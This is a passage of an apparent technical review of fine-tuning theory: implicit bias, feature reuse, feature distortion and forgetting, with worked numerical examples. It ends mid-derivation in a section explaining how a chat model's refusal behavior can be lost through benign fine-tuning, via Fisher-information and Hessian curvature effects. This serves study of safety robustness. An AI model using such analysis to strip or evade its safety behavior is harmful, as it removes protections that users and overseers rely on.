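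This difference matters when data is scarce. If only r of d features are relevant, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. However, the guarantee for the ℓ1 solution requires an exponentially small α, so practical networks probably fall between the two extremes. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the limiting result to deeper diagonal networks, where training minimizes a modified ℓ1 norm.

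In fine-tuning, the two layers usually start with different weights. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, solved this case as well. How fast β moves is proportional to w₊² + v₊² + w₋² + v₋², which plays the role that u² + v² played in the model f = uv. If the positive and negative copies start out equal, this sum is always √(k + 4β²), where √k = 2(w² + v²) at the start. Training then reaches the fitting solution with the lowest total penalty q_k(β), whose curvature is the reciprocal of that speed:

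q_k″(β) = 1/√(k + 4β²).

Integrating twice from zero gives

q_k(β) = (√k/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4β²/k) + (2β/√k) arcsinh(2β/√k)].

A feature with large starting weights is quick to change and therefore easy for fine-tuning to use. Pretraining leaves large weights on the features it used, which is how it influences the solution that fine-tuning reaches.

### The trade-off between reuse and sparsity

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, work out what this means for a network that starts pretraining with extremely small weights. After pretraining, they set every second-layer weight to the same value γ and replace both copies of each first-layer weight with their sum. The network then outputs zero for every input, but its first-layer weights still reflect which features pretraining used.

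Let β_PT be a feature's coefficient after pretraining and β its coefficient after fine-tuning. If β_PT is large compared with β, the penalty is proportional to β²/|β_PT|. This penalty is small for strongly inherited features, but it grows quadratically with β, so fine-tuning tends to use many of them rather than rely heavily on a few. If β_PT is tiny, the penalty is larger and nearly proportional to |β|, so fine-tuning uses as few of these features as possible.

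Two measures describe the cases in between. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when β rises by 1%. It is 2 for a quadratic penalty and 1 for an absolute value, so a lower ℓ-order means a stronger preference for sparse solutions. The pretraining dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the inherited coefficient, β_PT, rises by 1%. It is −1 when the penalty is inversely proportional to β_PT, and 0 when β_PT has no effect on the penalty.

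Lippl and Lindsey prove that the two measures always add up to 1, which they call a conservation law. For the diagonal network with γ = 0, this follows because the penalty equals |β_PT| times a function of the ratio β/β_PT. Raising both coefficients by 1% doesn't change the ratio, so it raises the penalty by exactly 1%, and the two measures must therefore sum to 1.

When β equals β_PT, the ℓ-order is 1.89 and the pretraining dependence is −0.89, so the network strongly favors inherited features but has little preference for using few of them. When β_PT is a tenth of β, the values are 1.43 and −0.43, and the network favors both inherited features and using few of them. Lippl and Lindsey call this middle range "nested feature selection" because fine-tuning tends to select a small subset of the features that pretraining had selected.

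Lippl and Lindsey tested this on networks with 1,000 inputs. Forty of the inputs mattered in pretraining, and a subset of those 40 mattered in the new task. Networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way did not learn much faster when the subset was smaller, but they did when all the weights were shrunk after pretraining. Shrinking works because the inherited strength of a feature depends on the square of its first-layer weight, so multiplying that weight by 0.32 cuts the effective β_PT to about a tenth.

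Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can also rotate a feature so that it responds to a slightly different combination of inputs. Lippl and Lindsey could not derive the exact solution that gradient descent reaches in these networks, so they analysed the solution that fits the data with the least change to the weights, and checked its predictions by training networks. Nested feature selection appeared in these networks without any rescaling. Pretraining also helped when the old and new features had similar but not identical directions (a cosine similarity of 0.9), as long as their strengths were comparable.

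### Three parameters of the starting point

A network that starts pretraining with tiny, equal layers is a special case. Anguita and colleagues extended the analysis to a wide range of starting weights, which they describe with three numbers:

- the absolute scale c = w² + v², measured before pretraining,
- the relative scale λ = (w² − v²)/c, also measured before pretraining, which runs from −1 (all the weight in the second layer) to 1 (all of it in the first), and
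- the value γ that the second layer receives before fine-tuning.

They keep the reset that makes the output zero. The penalty on each feature in fine-tuning is again q_k, with

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_PT/c)²)) + 2γ².

(The printed theorem has γ² as its last term, but its proof gives 2γ².) This formula assumes that training fits both tasks perfectly.

When c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature with a pretrained coefficient of 3.16 has a √k of about 6.32, and a new coefficient of 1 incurs a penalty of 0.078. For a feature that pretraining didn't use, √k is 0.004 and the same coefficient incurs a penalty of 2.95, about 38 times as large. Doubling the coefficient to 2 nearly quadruples the penalty on the inherited feature, to 0.31, but multiplies it by only 2.2 on the unused one. Fine-tuning will therefore tend to spread coefficients across inherited features and add few new features.

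When λ is changed to −0.99, nearly all the weight starts in the second layer. The penalty for a coefficient of 1 rises to 1.59 on the inherited feature and 5.26 on the unused one, so the inherited feature's penalty is still smaller, but only by a factor of about three. The ℓ-order on the inherited feature falls from 1.98 to 1.30. The network now drops unneeded inherited features more readily.

Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes, three of them limiting cases.

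| Regime | Start that leads to it | Solutions that fine-tuning favors |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, pretraining-independent | λ near −1, γ near 0 | few features, inherited or not |
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | c near 0, λ near 1, small γ | inherited features, without a preference for few |
| Lazy, pretraining-independent | very large c or γ | many small coefficients, inherited or not |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | intermediate values | few features, mostly inherited |

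In the third regime, every feature starts fine-tuning with very large weights, so the extra weight on inherited features makes almost no relative difference and pretraining provides almost no benefit.

No starting point gives both full pretraining dependence and full sparsity. Let h be the percentage by which k rises when β_PT rises by 1%. Anguita and colleagues show that h lies between 0 and 2, and that

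pretraining dependence = h(1 − ℓ-order)/2.

Full sparsity means an ℓ-order of 1, which makes the right-hand side zero whatever h is. A pretraining dependence close to −1 requires an ℓ-order close to 2. The conservation law therefore becomes an inequality, in which the two measures sum to between 1 and 2. Some starting weights give neither sparsity nor dependence on pretraining, as in the third regime, but none can bring the sum below 1. This is because when q_k is nearly linear in β, k affects it only through a logarithm, so even a large inherited weight lowers a feature's penalty only slightly.

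The best regime depends on the new task. Anguita and colleagues predicted the error on new tasks with the replica method, a generally non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and checked the predictions by training networks with 5,000 inputs. Pretraining used 10% of the features. When the new task used the same features, the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime needed the least data. When it used entirely different features, the nearly pretraining-independent rich regime did best. The intermediate regime did best when the new task used a small subset of the inherited features. If there was too little data to learn the pretraining task exactly, a negative λ could help even when both tasks used the same features, because it let fine-tuning correct errors from pretraining.

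In the example above, most of the effect of λ comes from the reset, which has no counterpart in ordinary fine-tuning. With λ = −0.99 and a pretrained coefficient of 3.16, the two copies of the first-layer weight end pretraining at about 1.34 and −1.16. Both are large, but the reset adds them together and leaves only 0.18. If the reset had used the larger weight for both copies, the penalty for a new coefficient of 1 on this feature would be about 0.14 instead of 1.59. Anguita and colleagues explain the effect of a negative λ differently, saying that the first layer remains comparatively small even after pretraining, but that isn't true in this example. Experiments would have to show whether relative scale matters in practical networks.

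### Rescaling image classifiers

Anguita and colleagues ran such experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random splits of the classes (an appendix gives 30 runs per plot). Before pretraining, they imitated a negative λ by multiplying the starting weights of the first layer and the first three of the network's four stages by a factor κ below 1.

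A smaller κ than usual improved accuracy on the two new classes. Increasing all the starting weights together reduced accuracy, and shrinking the final layer after pretraining improved it for intermediate numbers of examples. All three results are in the direction the theory predicts. However, the individual values of κ did not always rank in the predicted order, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Anguita and colleagues suggest that the optimizer may interact with the scale of the weights, and note that they could not control how many features the two tasks shared. The experiment supports starting the earlier layers smaller than usual, but doesn't show how much smaller.

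Anguita and colleagues also looked for signs of nested feature selection. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the network's internal representations occupy. It is 4 if the variation is spread evenly over four directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one. The effective number of shared dimensions estimates how many directions two sets of representations have in common. If fine-tuning selects a subset of the inherited features, the participation ratio should fall, and nearly all the remaining dimensions should be shared with the pretrained network. They found this pattern in the last layer for all three kinds of rescaling. The pattern is ambiguous for someone who wants to preserve old behavior, because that behavior may depend on the dimensions that disappear.

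A small κ also helped when the new task was reading house numbers and when the classes were split 60/40. It helped somewhat less with the Adam optimizer, and in that test Anguita and colleagues also pulled the weights back toward their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning, so the starting point was not the only influence on the result. In small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, shrinking the embedding layer's starting weights generally reduced the error after fine-tuning.

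A developer who downloads a checkpoint can't use κ, because it has to be set before pretraining, but can use Lippl and Lindsey's method, which rescales the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning. On the same CIFAR-100 task, shrinking ResNet-18's weights improved accuracy. Shrinking or enlarging the weights of a Vision Transformer, an image model built like a language model, reduced accuracy. The representation measures suggest that this model was already selecting a subset of its inherited features, and that shrinking its weights caused it to lose many of them. No formula yet gives the right scaling factor for a deep network, so a developer would have to find it by trial. Accuracy on the new classes was the only measure of success in both sets of experiments.

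### Keeping the pretrained predictor

Resetting the output to zero simplifies the mathematics but deletes the behavior whose survival is in question. Anguita and colleagues chose the reset because, without it, fine-tuning also favors coefficients with the same sign as in pretraining, which would obscure the effect of shared features. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies this preference for inherited signs. Its network starts fine-tuning with its pretrained coefficients β⁰ intact, as a language model does when a developer continues to train it with its original output layer.

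They write each coefficient as a single product β = uv and set u² − v² = 2μ at the start. Training preserves this difference, and they let μ approach zero while holding β⁰ fixed. For each feature, let φ be the function with slope

φ′(β) = ½ arcsinh(β/μ).

Among the solutions that fit the new data, training reaches the one with the smallest total of

D(β, β⁰) = φ(β) − φ(β⁰) − φ′(β⁰)(β − β⁰).

This is the gap between φ and its tangent line at the pretrained coefficient, so keeping a coefficient unchanged costs nothing.

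To find the limit, divide everything by ½ log(1/μ). As μ shrinks, the slope φ′(β) divided by this number approaches 1 for any positive β and −1 for any negative β, and it is always 0 at β = 0. The function φ itself therefore approaches |β|. For a feature that pretraining did not use, β⁰ and the slope of the tangent are both zero, so the cost is |β|. For an inherited feature, the cost is

|β| − |β⁰| − sign(β⁰)(β − β⁰) = |β| − sign(β⁰)β.

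If the new coefficient has the same sign as the old one, the two terms cancel and the penalty is zero. If the sign has changed, they add up to 2|β|.

In this limit, reversing a feature's sign thus carries twice the penalty of adding a new feature. An inherited feature that keeps its sign carries no penalty at any new size, even if its coefficient shrinks from 3.16 to 1 or 0.01. The old coefficient's size affects only a smaller correction. With μ = 0.001 and an old coefficient of 3.16, the penalties before dividing are about 0.5 for a new coefficient of 1, 9.3 for −1, and 3.3 for a coefficient of 1 on an unused feature. As μ shrinks further, the first penalty stays at about 0.5, while the other two keep growing.

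### How much data the inherited features save

Declèves and colleagues use the limiting penalty to work out how many examples fine-tuning needs. Suppose the new task depends on s of d features. Pretraining supplies some of these with the right sign, and the other m are either missing or have the wrong sign. If pretraining also supplied f₀ features that the new task doesn't need, and the data contains no noise, then training recovers the correct coefficients with high probability once the number of examples is of order

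s + f₀ + m log d.

The term s + f₀ comes from estimating coefficients for features that are already candidates. The factor log d comes from searching for features, and it applies only to the m features that training has to find or correct. For example, with d = 10,000, s = 50 and f₀ = 0, the expression is about 96 if pretraining supplied 45 of the 50 features correctly (m = 5), and about 510 if it supplied none (m = 50). The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these numbers show only the rough size of the reduction.

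With noisy data, the solution at the end of training also uses irrelevant features to fit the noise. Declèves and colleagues therefore follow the path that training takes. In the limit of small μ, this path is a series of jumps. The network first refits the inherited features to the new data without letting any of them change sign, so those with the wrong sign drop to zero. Each inactive feature then has a counter that moves in proportion to its gradient, and the feature can become active when the counter reaches 1 or −1. The counter for a missing feature starts at 0 and has to move by 1, while the counter for an inherited feature with the wrong sign starts at the opposite end and has to move by 2.

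Given enough data, all the relevant features enter before any new irrelevant one does. If training stops at that point, the network has found the signal without yet fitting the noise. Declèves and colleagues also provide a rule for when to stop, which ends training once the next new feature's gradient is too small to distinguish from noise. The required number of examples now includes the additional terms m² and mf₀, which they suspect come from their method of proof and not from training itself.

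The rule prevents new mistakes but doesn't remove inherited ones. Features the new task doesn't need may still be active when training stops, because the limiting penalty doesn't push them toward zero. Declèves and colleagues compare this with a weighted Lasso, a regression method that explicitly penalizes every coefficient, but penalizes inherited features less. The weighted Lasso removes the unneeded features, and incorrect inherited signs don't hurt it. Neither method always needs less data.

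### What this implies for old behavior

So far, success has meant good performance on the new task, but some results that are good by that measure are bad for preserving old behavior. Suppose a feature supports an old behavior but is useless for the new task. In Declèves and colleagues' analysis, this feature counts as an inherited mistake. When their noise-free theorem applies, the correct solution gives the feature a coefficient of zero, so learning the new task perfectly erases the old behavior. Early stopping may leave the feature active, but not necessarily strongly enough to have an effect.

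The theorem applies to data in which every feature varies at random, which makes old behavior harder to preserve. In a diagonal network, features don't interact, so a feature that is zero in every fine-tuning example has zero gradient and its coefficient never changes. The null space gives the same protection. In a deep network, features share layers, so training on other inputs can still alter a feature that is absent from the fine-tuning examples.

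Theories of less restricted networks have mostly kept the same measure of success. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) treats very wide nonlinear networks and sets the richness of pretraining and of later training separately. It finds that rich pretraining improves learning of the new task when pretraining data is plentiful, but that when this data is scarce, the network can overfit its features to it, which hurts learning of the new task.

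The most relevant measurements of performance on old tasks come from Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*. They trained image classifiers on one task after another and measured forgetting as the average relative drop in accuracy on earlier tasks. A single setting controlled how much the features changed, from 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). On CIFAR-10, forgetting stayed low up to a setting of about 0.1 and then rose sharply. Average accuracy across all tasks peaked at about 0.1, whereas networks trained on all the classes together kept improving as the setting rose. Forgetting was strongly correlated with how much the features changed.

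This suggests that starting weights chosen to speed up the learning of new features may put old behavior at greater risk. It doesn't directly contradict Anguita and colleagues, who did not measure forgetting and whose best networks both reused and refined old features. The setting in Graldi and colleagues' experiments also changes the output scale and the learning rate, so the experiments did not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

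However, when each task contained many classes, and the tasks therefore resembled one another, forgetting fell again at the richest settings. The features learned on the first task were good enough for the later tasks, and further training barely changed them. Graldi and colleagues call this a pretraining effect. It gives some hope for large pretrained models, whose features already cover a great deal, but only where those features are useful for the new task.

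The balance of starting weights between layers may also affect forgetting. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee et al., 2025) shows that an imbalance between layers can make individual neurons more likely to specialize in particular features. Earlier work found that forgetting is worst when two tasks are moderately similar, and attributed this to the reuse of specialized neurons. Jarvis and colleagues find that in networks without specialized neurons, forgetting instead changes steadily in one direction as the tasks become more similar. Two networks that have learned the same first task can therefore differ in which second task would cause the most forgetting.

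## The output layer's starting value and the distortion of inherited features

In the diagonal networks above, the starting value of a new output layer affected how much fine-tuning relied on inherited features. In networks whose layers mix their inputs, this value can also determine whether the inherited features stay consistent across inputs.

A model whose new output layer has random weights gets most of its first answers wrong, however good its features are. Training propagates these errors back through the output layer, which changes the features that the lower layers compute for inputs in the fine-tuning data. Features for very different inputs change less. The output layer learns to use the changed features, so it makes more errors on inputs whose features changed less. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues,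 2022) named this problem feature distortion.

### Distortion in a two-layer network

Kumar and colleagues analysed a linear network with the output v · Bx, where the matrix B computes the features and v is the output layer. A training step on an input x changes B in proportion to v, the error and x, so larger errors cause larger changes. If another input is orthogonal to all the training inputs, its features don't change.

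Suppose the pretrained layer computes a single feature, x₁ + x₂, and the correct answer to the new task is also x₁ + x₂, so the ideal output weight is 1. The fine-tuning set contains only the input (1, 0), with target 1. If the practitioner freezes the feature and trains only the output weight, the weight reaches 1 and the network is correct on every input.

Now let the output weight v start at 0 and train both layers at the same rate. The training example doesn't affect the coefficient of x₂, so the feature becomes b₁x₁ + x₂. As in the model f = uv, the difference v² − b₁² stays constant, here at −1, so training ends with v at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the network's output for (1, 0) is correct, but its output for (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1.

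Stopping training early doesn't help, because the output for (0, 1) equals v, which rises from 0 to 0.79 without reaching the correct value of 1. If v starts at 2, it falls only to about 1.82, so the output is still too high. If v starts at 1, there is no error and neither layer changes.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the test inputs include directions missing from the training data, the error of full fine-tuning stays above a positive bound throughout training. The bound rises with the mismatch between the starting output layer and the ideal one.

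Their remedy is to train the output layer alone until it fits the new data as well as it can, and then train the whole network. This changes only the starting point of the second stage and doesn't constrain later updates. They prove that if the inherited features are perfect for the new task, this start keeps the error on unfamiliar inputs at zero throughout training. They could not prove a similar result for imperfect features.

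### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They fine-tuned the classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten others that contained the same categories in a different form. For example, one classifier trained on sketches was tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

| Training method | Average accuracy, same kind of images | Average accuracy, different images |
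|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On the sketch task, full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on images that differed from the training images, compared with 79.7% for training the output layer alone and 80.7% for the two-stage method. Full fine-tuning did better than training the output layer alone when the test images closely resembled the training images or when the pretrained features were worse, and both exceptions are consistent with the theory.

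The measured changes in features agree less well with the prediction. On a dataset of animal images, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but those of unfamiliar images moved 89% as far, whereas in the linear network they can stay unchanged. Training the output layer first reduced the two distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. This method's advantage may therefore come largely from changing all the features less, and only partly from removing the mismatch between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

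### The size of the output layer

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the explanation to language models by splitting the neural tangent kernel into two parts. Let φ(x) be the features of an input, J(x) their slopes with respect to the weights of the lower layers, and V the output layer's starting weights. The kernel is then

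K(x, x′) = (φ(x) · φ(x′) + 1)I + V J(x)J(x′)ᵀ Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term describes learning in the output layer, which would occur even with frozen features. The second describes learning through changes in the features. In the same approximation, one step on the training inputs xᵢ with learning rate η changes the features of x by

Δφ(x) = η Σᵢ J(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀ Vᵀ δᵢ.

The error vector δᵢ is the correct label's vector (1 for that label and 0 for the others) minus the predicted probabilities. Training the output layer first makes these errors smaller, so the features change less.

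In these formulas, the size of V also matters. Doubling V doubles the change in the features but quadruples the effect of that change on the output, because V appears twice in the second term of the kernel. The features then need to move only half as far to produce a given change in the output. A large output layer can therefore protect the features, provided the learning rate is low enough. This is similar to the diagonal networks, where a large output layer made training lazy.

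Training the output layer first makes its weights much larger. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the model assigns higher probability to correct answers, and with frozen features the model can raise that probability only by enlarging its output weights. In Tomihari and Sato's experiment with RoBERTa-base on Amazon reviews, training the output layer first raised its norm from 0.95 to 120. Full fine-tuning from a random output layer left the norm at 0.95 and moved the features of the reviews by an average distance of 19.4. Training the output layer first reduced this distance to 2.27.

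Tomihari and Sato also multiplied the output layer's starting weights by different factors to separate the effect of their size from that of their accuracy. Larger weights almost always led to smaller feature changes, even when the layer was random. When the weights were large, the features generally changed less with an output layer that had first learned the task than with a random one, except on the smallest dataset, which had 225 training examples. Larger output weights can also make a model overconfident, but dividing its outputs by a suitable constant after training largely corrects this.

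### Smaller changes without better accuracy

In the linear network, Tomihari and Sato show that LoRA leaves the first term of the kernel unchanged and approximately multiplies the second by σ²r, where r is the adapter's rank and σ² is the variance of its random starting values. LoRA should therefore behave much like full fine-tuning with a different balance between the output layer and the features, so the two-stage method should help LoRA too.

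It did reduce the feature changes. On Amazon reviews, the average distance fell from 11.6 with ordinary LoRA to 2.24. But accuracy on other kinds of text did not follow the same pattern. The table gives averages over five runs for models trained on Amazon reviews. The task in the other three datasets is also to identify the sentiment of a text.

| Test set | Full fine-tuning | Output layer first, then full | LoRA | Output layer first, then LoRA |
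|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 88.7% | 88.9% | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| DynaSent | 44.3% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 43.4% |
| SemEval | 52.2% | 52.0% | 55.3% | 48.8% |
| SST-5 | 72.5% | 73.8% | 72.9% | 72.3% |

Training the output layer before LoRA improved accuracy on Amazon reviews but reduced it by 6.5 points on SemEval and 3.3 on DynaSent. The difference on SST-5 was smaller than the variation between runs. On all three unfamiliar datasets, the features moved at most about a third as far as under ordinary LoRA, so small feature changes don't guarantee better answers on unfamiliar text. Accuracy may have fallen because the output layer had already fitted patterns specific to Amazon reviews, which the small later changes could not correct.

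The method helps more clearly when ordinary LoRA fails to train. On the film reviews in SST-2, LoRA scored 50.9% in all five runs, the same as a model that always gives one answer. It scored 94.2% when the output layer was trained first. Tomihari and Sato tested only one small model, and their theory covers a single pass over the data in which the kernel stays fixed.

### Learning a new feature at two speeds

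The guarantee for training the output layer first applies when the inherited features are sufficient for the new task. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task that needs one more feature. The correct answer is a sum of m + 1 ReLU neurons, each responding to one direction in a d-dimensional input. Pretraining has found m of these directions exactly. The network also contains one unused neuron, with a random direction and very small input weights.

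In their method, the output layer learns much faster than the layer below. In the limit they analyse, it reaches its best values instantly after every change in the lower layer. The inherited neurons then stay almost still while the unused one turns toward the missing direction.

This happens because neurons with smaller input weights turn faster. A neuron with input weights w and output weight a contributes a · max(0, w · x). If w is 1,000 times shorter, a must be 1,000 times larger to give the same contribution, and the fast output layer makes this adjustment. The gradient for w is proportional to a, so it is also 1,000 times larger. A movement of a given length also turns a vector that is 1,000 times shorter through an angle about 1,000 times larger. Together, these effects make the small neuron turn a million times faster, so its turning speed scales with the inverse square of its starting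 norm.

During training, the neuron's weight vector w changes direction but keeps the same length. Lengthening w would have the same effect on the output as increasing the output weight a, which is already at its best value. The gradient along w is therefore zero, and the difference in speed lasts throughout training.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that, as the unused neuron's starting size approaches zero, the neuron learns the missing direction with high probability from on the order of d examples. Learning all m + 1 directions from scratch would take at least on the order of md examples. Ignoring constant factors, which the theorem leaves out, these amounts are 500 and 10,000 when m = 20 and d = 500.

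### Why training the output layer first fails here

Before the network learns the new feature, the best output layer uses the inherited features to compensate for its absence. Each inherited neuron should have an output weight of 1, but with 20 inherited neurons at right angles to one another, the best initial value is about 1.04, even with unlimited data. As the network learns the new feature, these weights have to fall to 1. If all layers train at the same rate, the inherited neurons move during this correction and start to fit peculiarities of the fine-tuning data.

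In an experiment with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples, the two-stage method's error on new data was lowest after about 160 passes, before it had learned the new feature, and then rose. By 5,000 passes it had partly learned this feature but had distorted the old ones about as much as full fine-tuning. Predictions got worse even when the inherited neurons had changed very little, with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 to their original directions. When trained at two speeds, the network learned the new feature with almost no distortion of the old ones.

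A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights worked about as well, provided it applied only to the lower layer. The unused neuron's weights are so small that turning it in any direction adds little to the penalty, while turning an inherited neuron adds much more.

The theorem assumes that:

- the features are at right angles to one another and have equal length,
- the inputs are random Gaussian vectors and the labels contain no noise,
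- the new task uses every inherited feature and needs exactly one new one, and
- d is at least a constant times m².

Under the last condition, the unused neuron will likely start almost at right angles to the inherited ones. If it doesn't, it may settle in a wrong direction. Meeting this condition with 100 inherited features would require an input with on the order of 10,000 dimensions.

The experiments relax some of these assumptions. In one, Boursier and Flammarion pretrained a network of 100 neurons on 20 features, then fine-tuned it on 10 of them and a new one. When trained at two speeds, the network again learned the new feature with little distortion, but this took more examples and more passes over the data.

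The method does not show that a starting point alone can protect old features, because it combines a small neuron at the start with a difference in learning rates (a factor of 1,000 in the experiments) throughout training. The measure of distortion can also overstate how much old behavior survives, because Boursier and Flammarion retrain the output layer on the old task before they test the features. In the experiment that reused only ten of the old features, a network that fits the new task perfectly gives the other ten no weight in its output, so it no longer gives its old answers even if the directions of those ten survive.

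### Language models that keep their output layer

Replacing the output layer is still common for tasks with a fixed set of answers. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) replaces the layer that predicts words in small language models with a single vector that scores each candidate answer (1,024 weights for Qwen3-0.6B). Most fine-tuning of chat models, however, keeps the original output layer and so avoids the errors caused by a randomly initialized one.

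The new data can still cause large errors, because the error on a token depends on how well the model already predicts it. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1, but if the probability is 0.01, the error is 0.99. Tomihari and Sato's formula for the change in features applies to any output layer, so we should expect text that the model predicts poorly to change its features more than text it predicts well, other things being equal.

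An output layer trained on the new data is also a poor substitute for the original one. In their runs without prompts, Malladi and colleagues first trained the new classifier on frozen features, which removed the errors of a random layer. The kernel still fitted those runs worse than the ones with prompts.

Keeping the output layer also changes the goal. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the model should apply what it learns to unfamiliar inputs, but to preserve old behavior, it should keep giving the same answers to those inputs. Suppose the earlier two-layer network starts with an output weight of 1, so that it outputs 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the new data, the target for (1, 0) is 2, but the output for (0, 1) should remain 1.

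| Trained part | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight only | 2 | 2 |
| Both layers, at the same rate | 2 | 1.41 |
| Feature only | 2 | 1 |

Training only the output weight avoids distortion completely but changes the old answer most, because every input shares that weight. Freezing the output weight preserves the old answer. So for a chat model that must keep refusing harmful requests, an output layer that trains quickly could be riskier than a frozen one, even if it leaves the features intact. The protection in the last row is exact only for orthogonal inputs to a linear network. In a deep network, features for unfamiliar inputs also move, as Kumar and colleagues measured.

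The models in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* also kept their output layer. In the grammar experiments, they stopped using the omitted rules long before their representations of those rules deteriorated.

The time until the behavior disappeared was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, as expected if updates keep pointing in the same direction. The time until the representations deteriorated was proportional to 1/η², as expected from random noise in the updates, which largely cancels and so takes longer to add up. Large errors at the start of training can't explain such slow deterioration.

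The same order appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. Until then, the model recovered its French immediately when French text returned to the training data. Experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-writing model, showed a similar separation only in some cases.

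In the grammar experiments, pulling the weights back toward their starting values throughout training could preserve the representations of the omitted rules, but it did not delay the loss of the behavior.

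## Why a harmless first step can still lead to lost safety behavior

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer et al., February 2026) explains why a chat model's refusals may not survive fine-tuning on mathematics problems, even if the gradient is almost orthogonal to the directions in weight space that the refusals depend on. The paper accepts that there are only a few such directions in a model with billions of weights, and that a gradient computed from mathematics problems has no particular reason to point along them.

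### How few directions safety depends on

Springer and colleagues make the argument precise with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to each direction in weight space. Let δ be the change in the weights since the aligned checkpoint. The alignment loss is the KL divergence, the average amount by which the log-probability of the checkpoint's own answers has fallen. It is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so its slope there is also zero, and for small changes

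alignment loss ≈ ½δᵀFδ.

Suppose a model has two weights, and F is 0 for the first and 100 for the second. Changing the second weight by 0.1 has a calculated effect of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while the same change to the first has a calculated effect of 0. In a model with 3 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, a random update would have on average one thirty-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

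Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, use the same formula to define a safe region for the total change in the weights. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow in the sensitive directions and long in the others. Checking only the first gradient, as in the reassuring argument, is a much weaker test.

There is fairly good evidence that safety depends on few directions. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues were far larger than the rest. A matrix averaged from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues in any model, so only the steep decline among these counts as evidence. Guo and colleagues used 100 examples each for refusals and science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science. *Safety at One Shot*, a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, reports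 that different refusal examples produce very similar gradients, so its method can use one example instead of a whole batch.

However, these few directions may not be reserved for safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that the main directions of weight change in helpful and harmful training overlap strongly and finds no subspace specific to safety. If ordinary learning uses the same directions as refusal, the initial gradient isn't orthogonal to them, so fine-tuning can damage refusals from the first step.

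### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues concentrate on the harder case, in which the first gradient really is almost orthogonal to the sensitive directions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the checkpoint, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Let P be the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

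- Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: the change in the gradient does have a component there, so ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

Let t be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Under very small steps, the weights follow the path

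θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³).

Because of initial orthogonality, the first term contributes almost no movement in the sensitive directions. The second term still contributes because of curvature coupling, so movement in these directions grows like t². The alignment loss depends on the square of this movement, so it should grow like t⁴.

### A path that bends

A linear model with two weights and squared loss is enough to show the effect. Suppose the fine-tuning data consists of two examples, whose outputs have gradients (1, 1) and (2, −1). Both outputs start 1 above their targets, so both residuals are 1, and the total gradient is

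1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (2, −1) = (3, 0).

Now suppose that refusals depend only on the second weight. With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes the weights by (−0.3, 0) and leaves the second weight alone. But it also lowers the residuals to 0.7 and 0.4, so the next gradient is

0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (2, −1) = (1.5, 0.3).

The second step therefore changes the second weight by −0.03. At the start, the two examples had equal and opposite effects on this weight, but the effects stopped cancelling because the model learned one example faster than the other.

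The Hessian here has rows (5, −1) and (−1, 2), so Hg = (15, −3). Under very small steps, the weights change by about

(−3t + 7.5t², −1.5t²),

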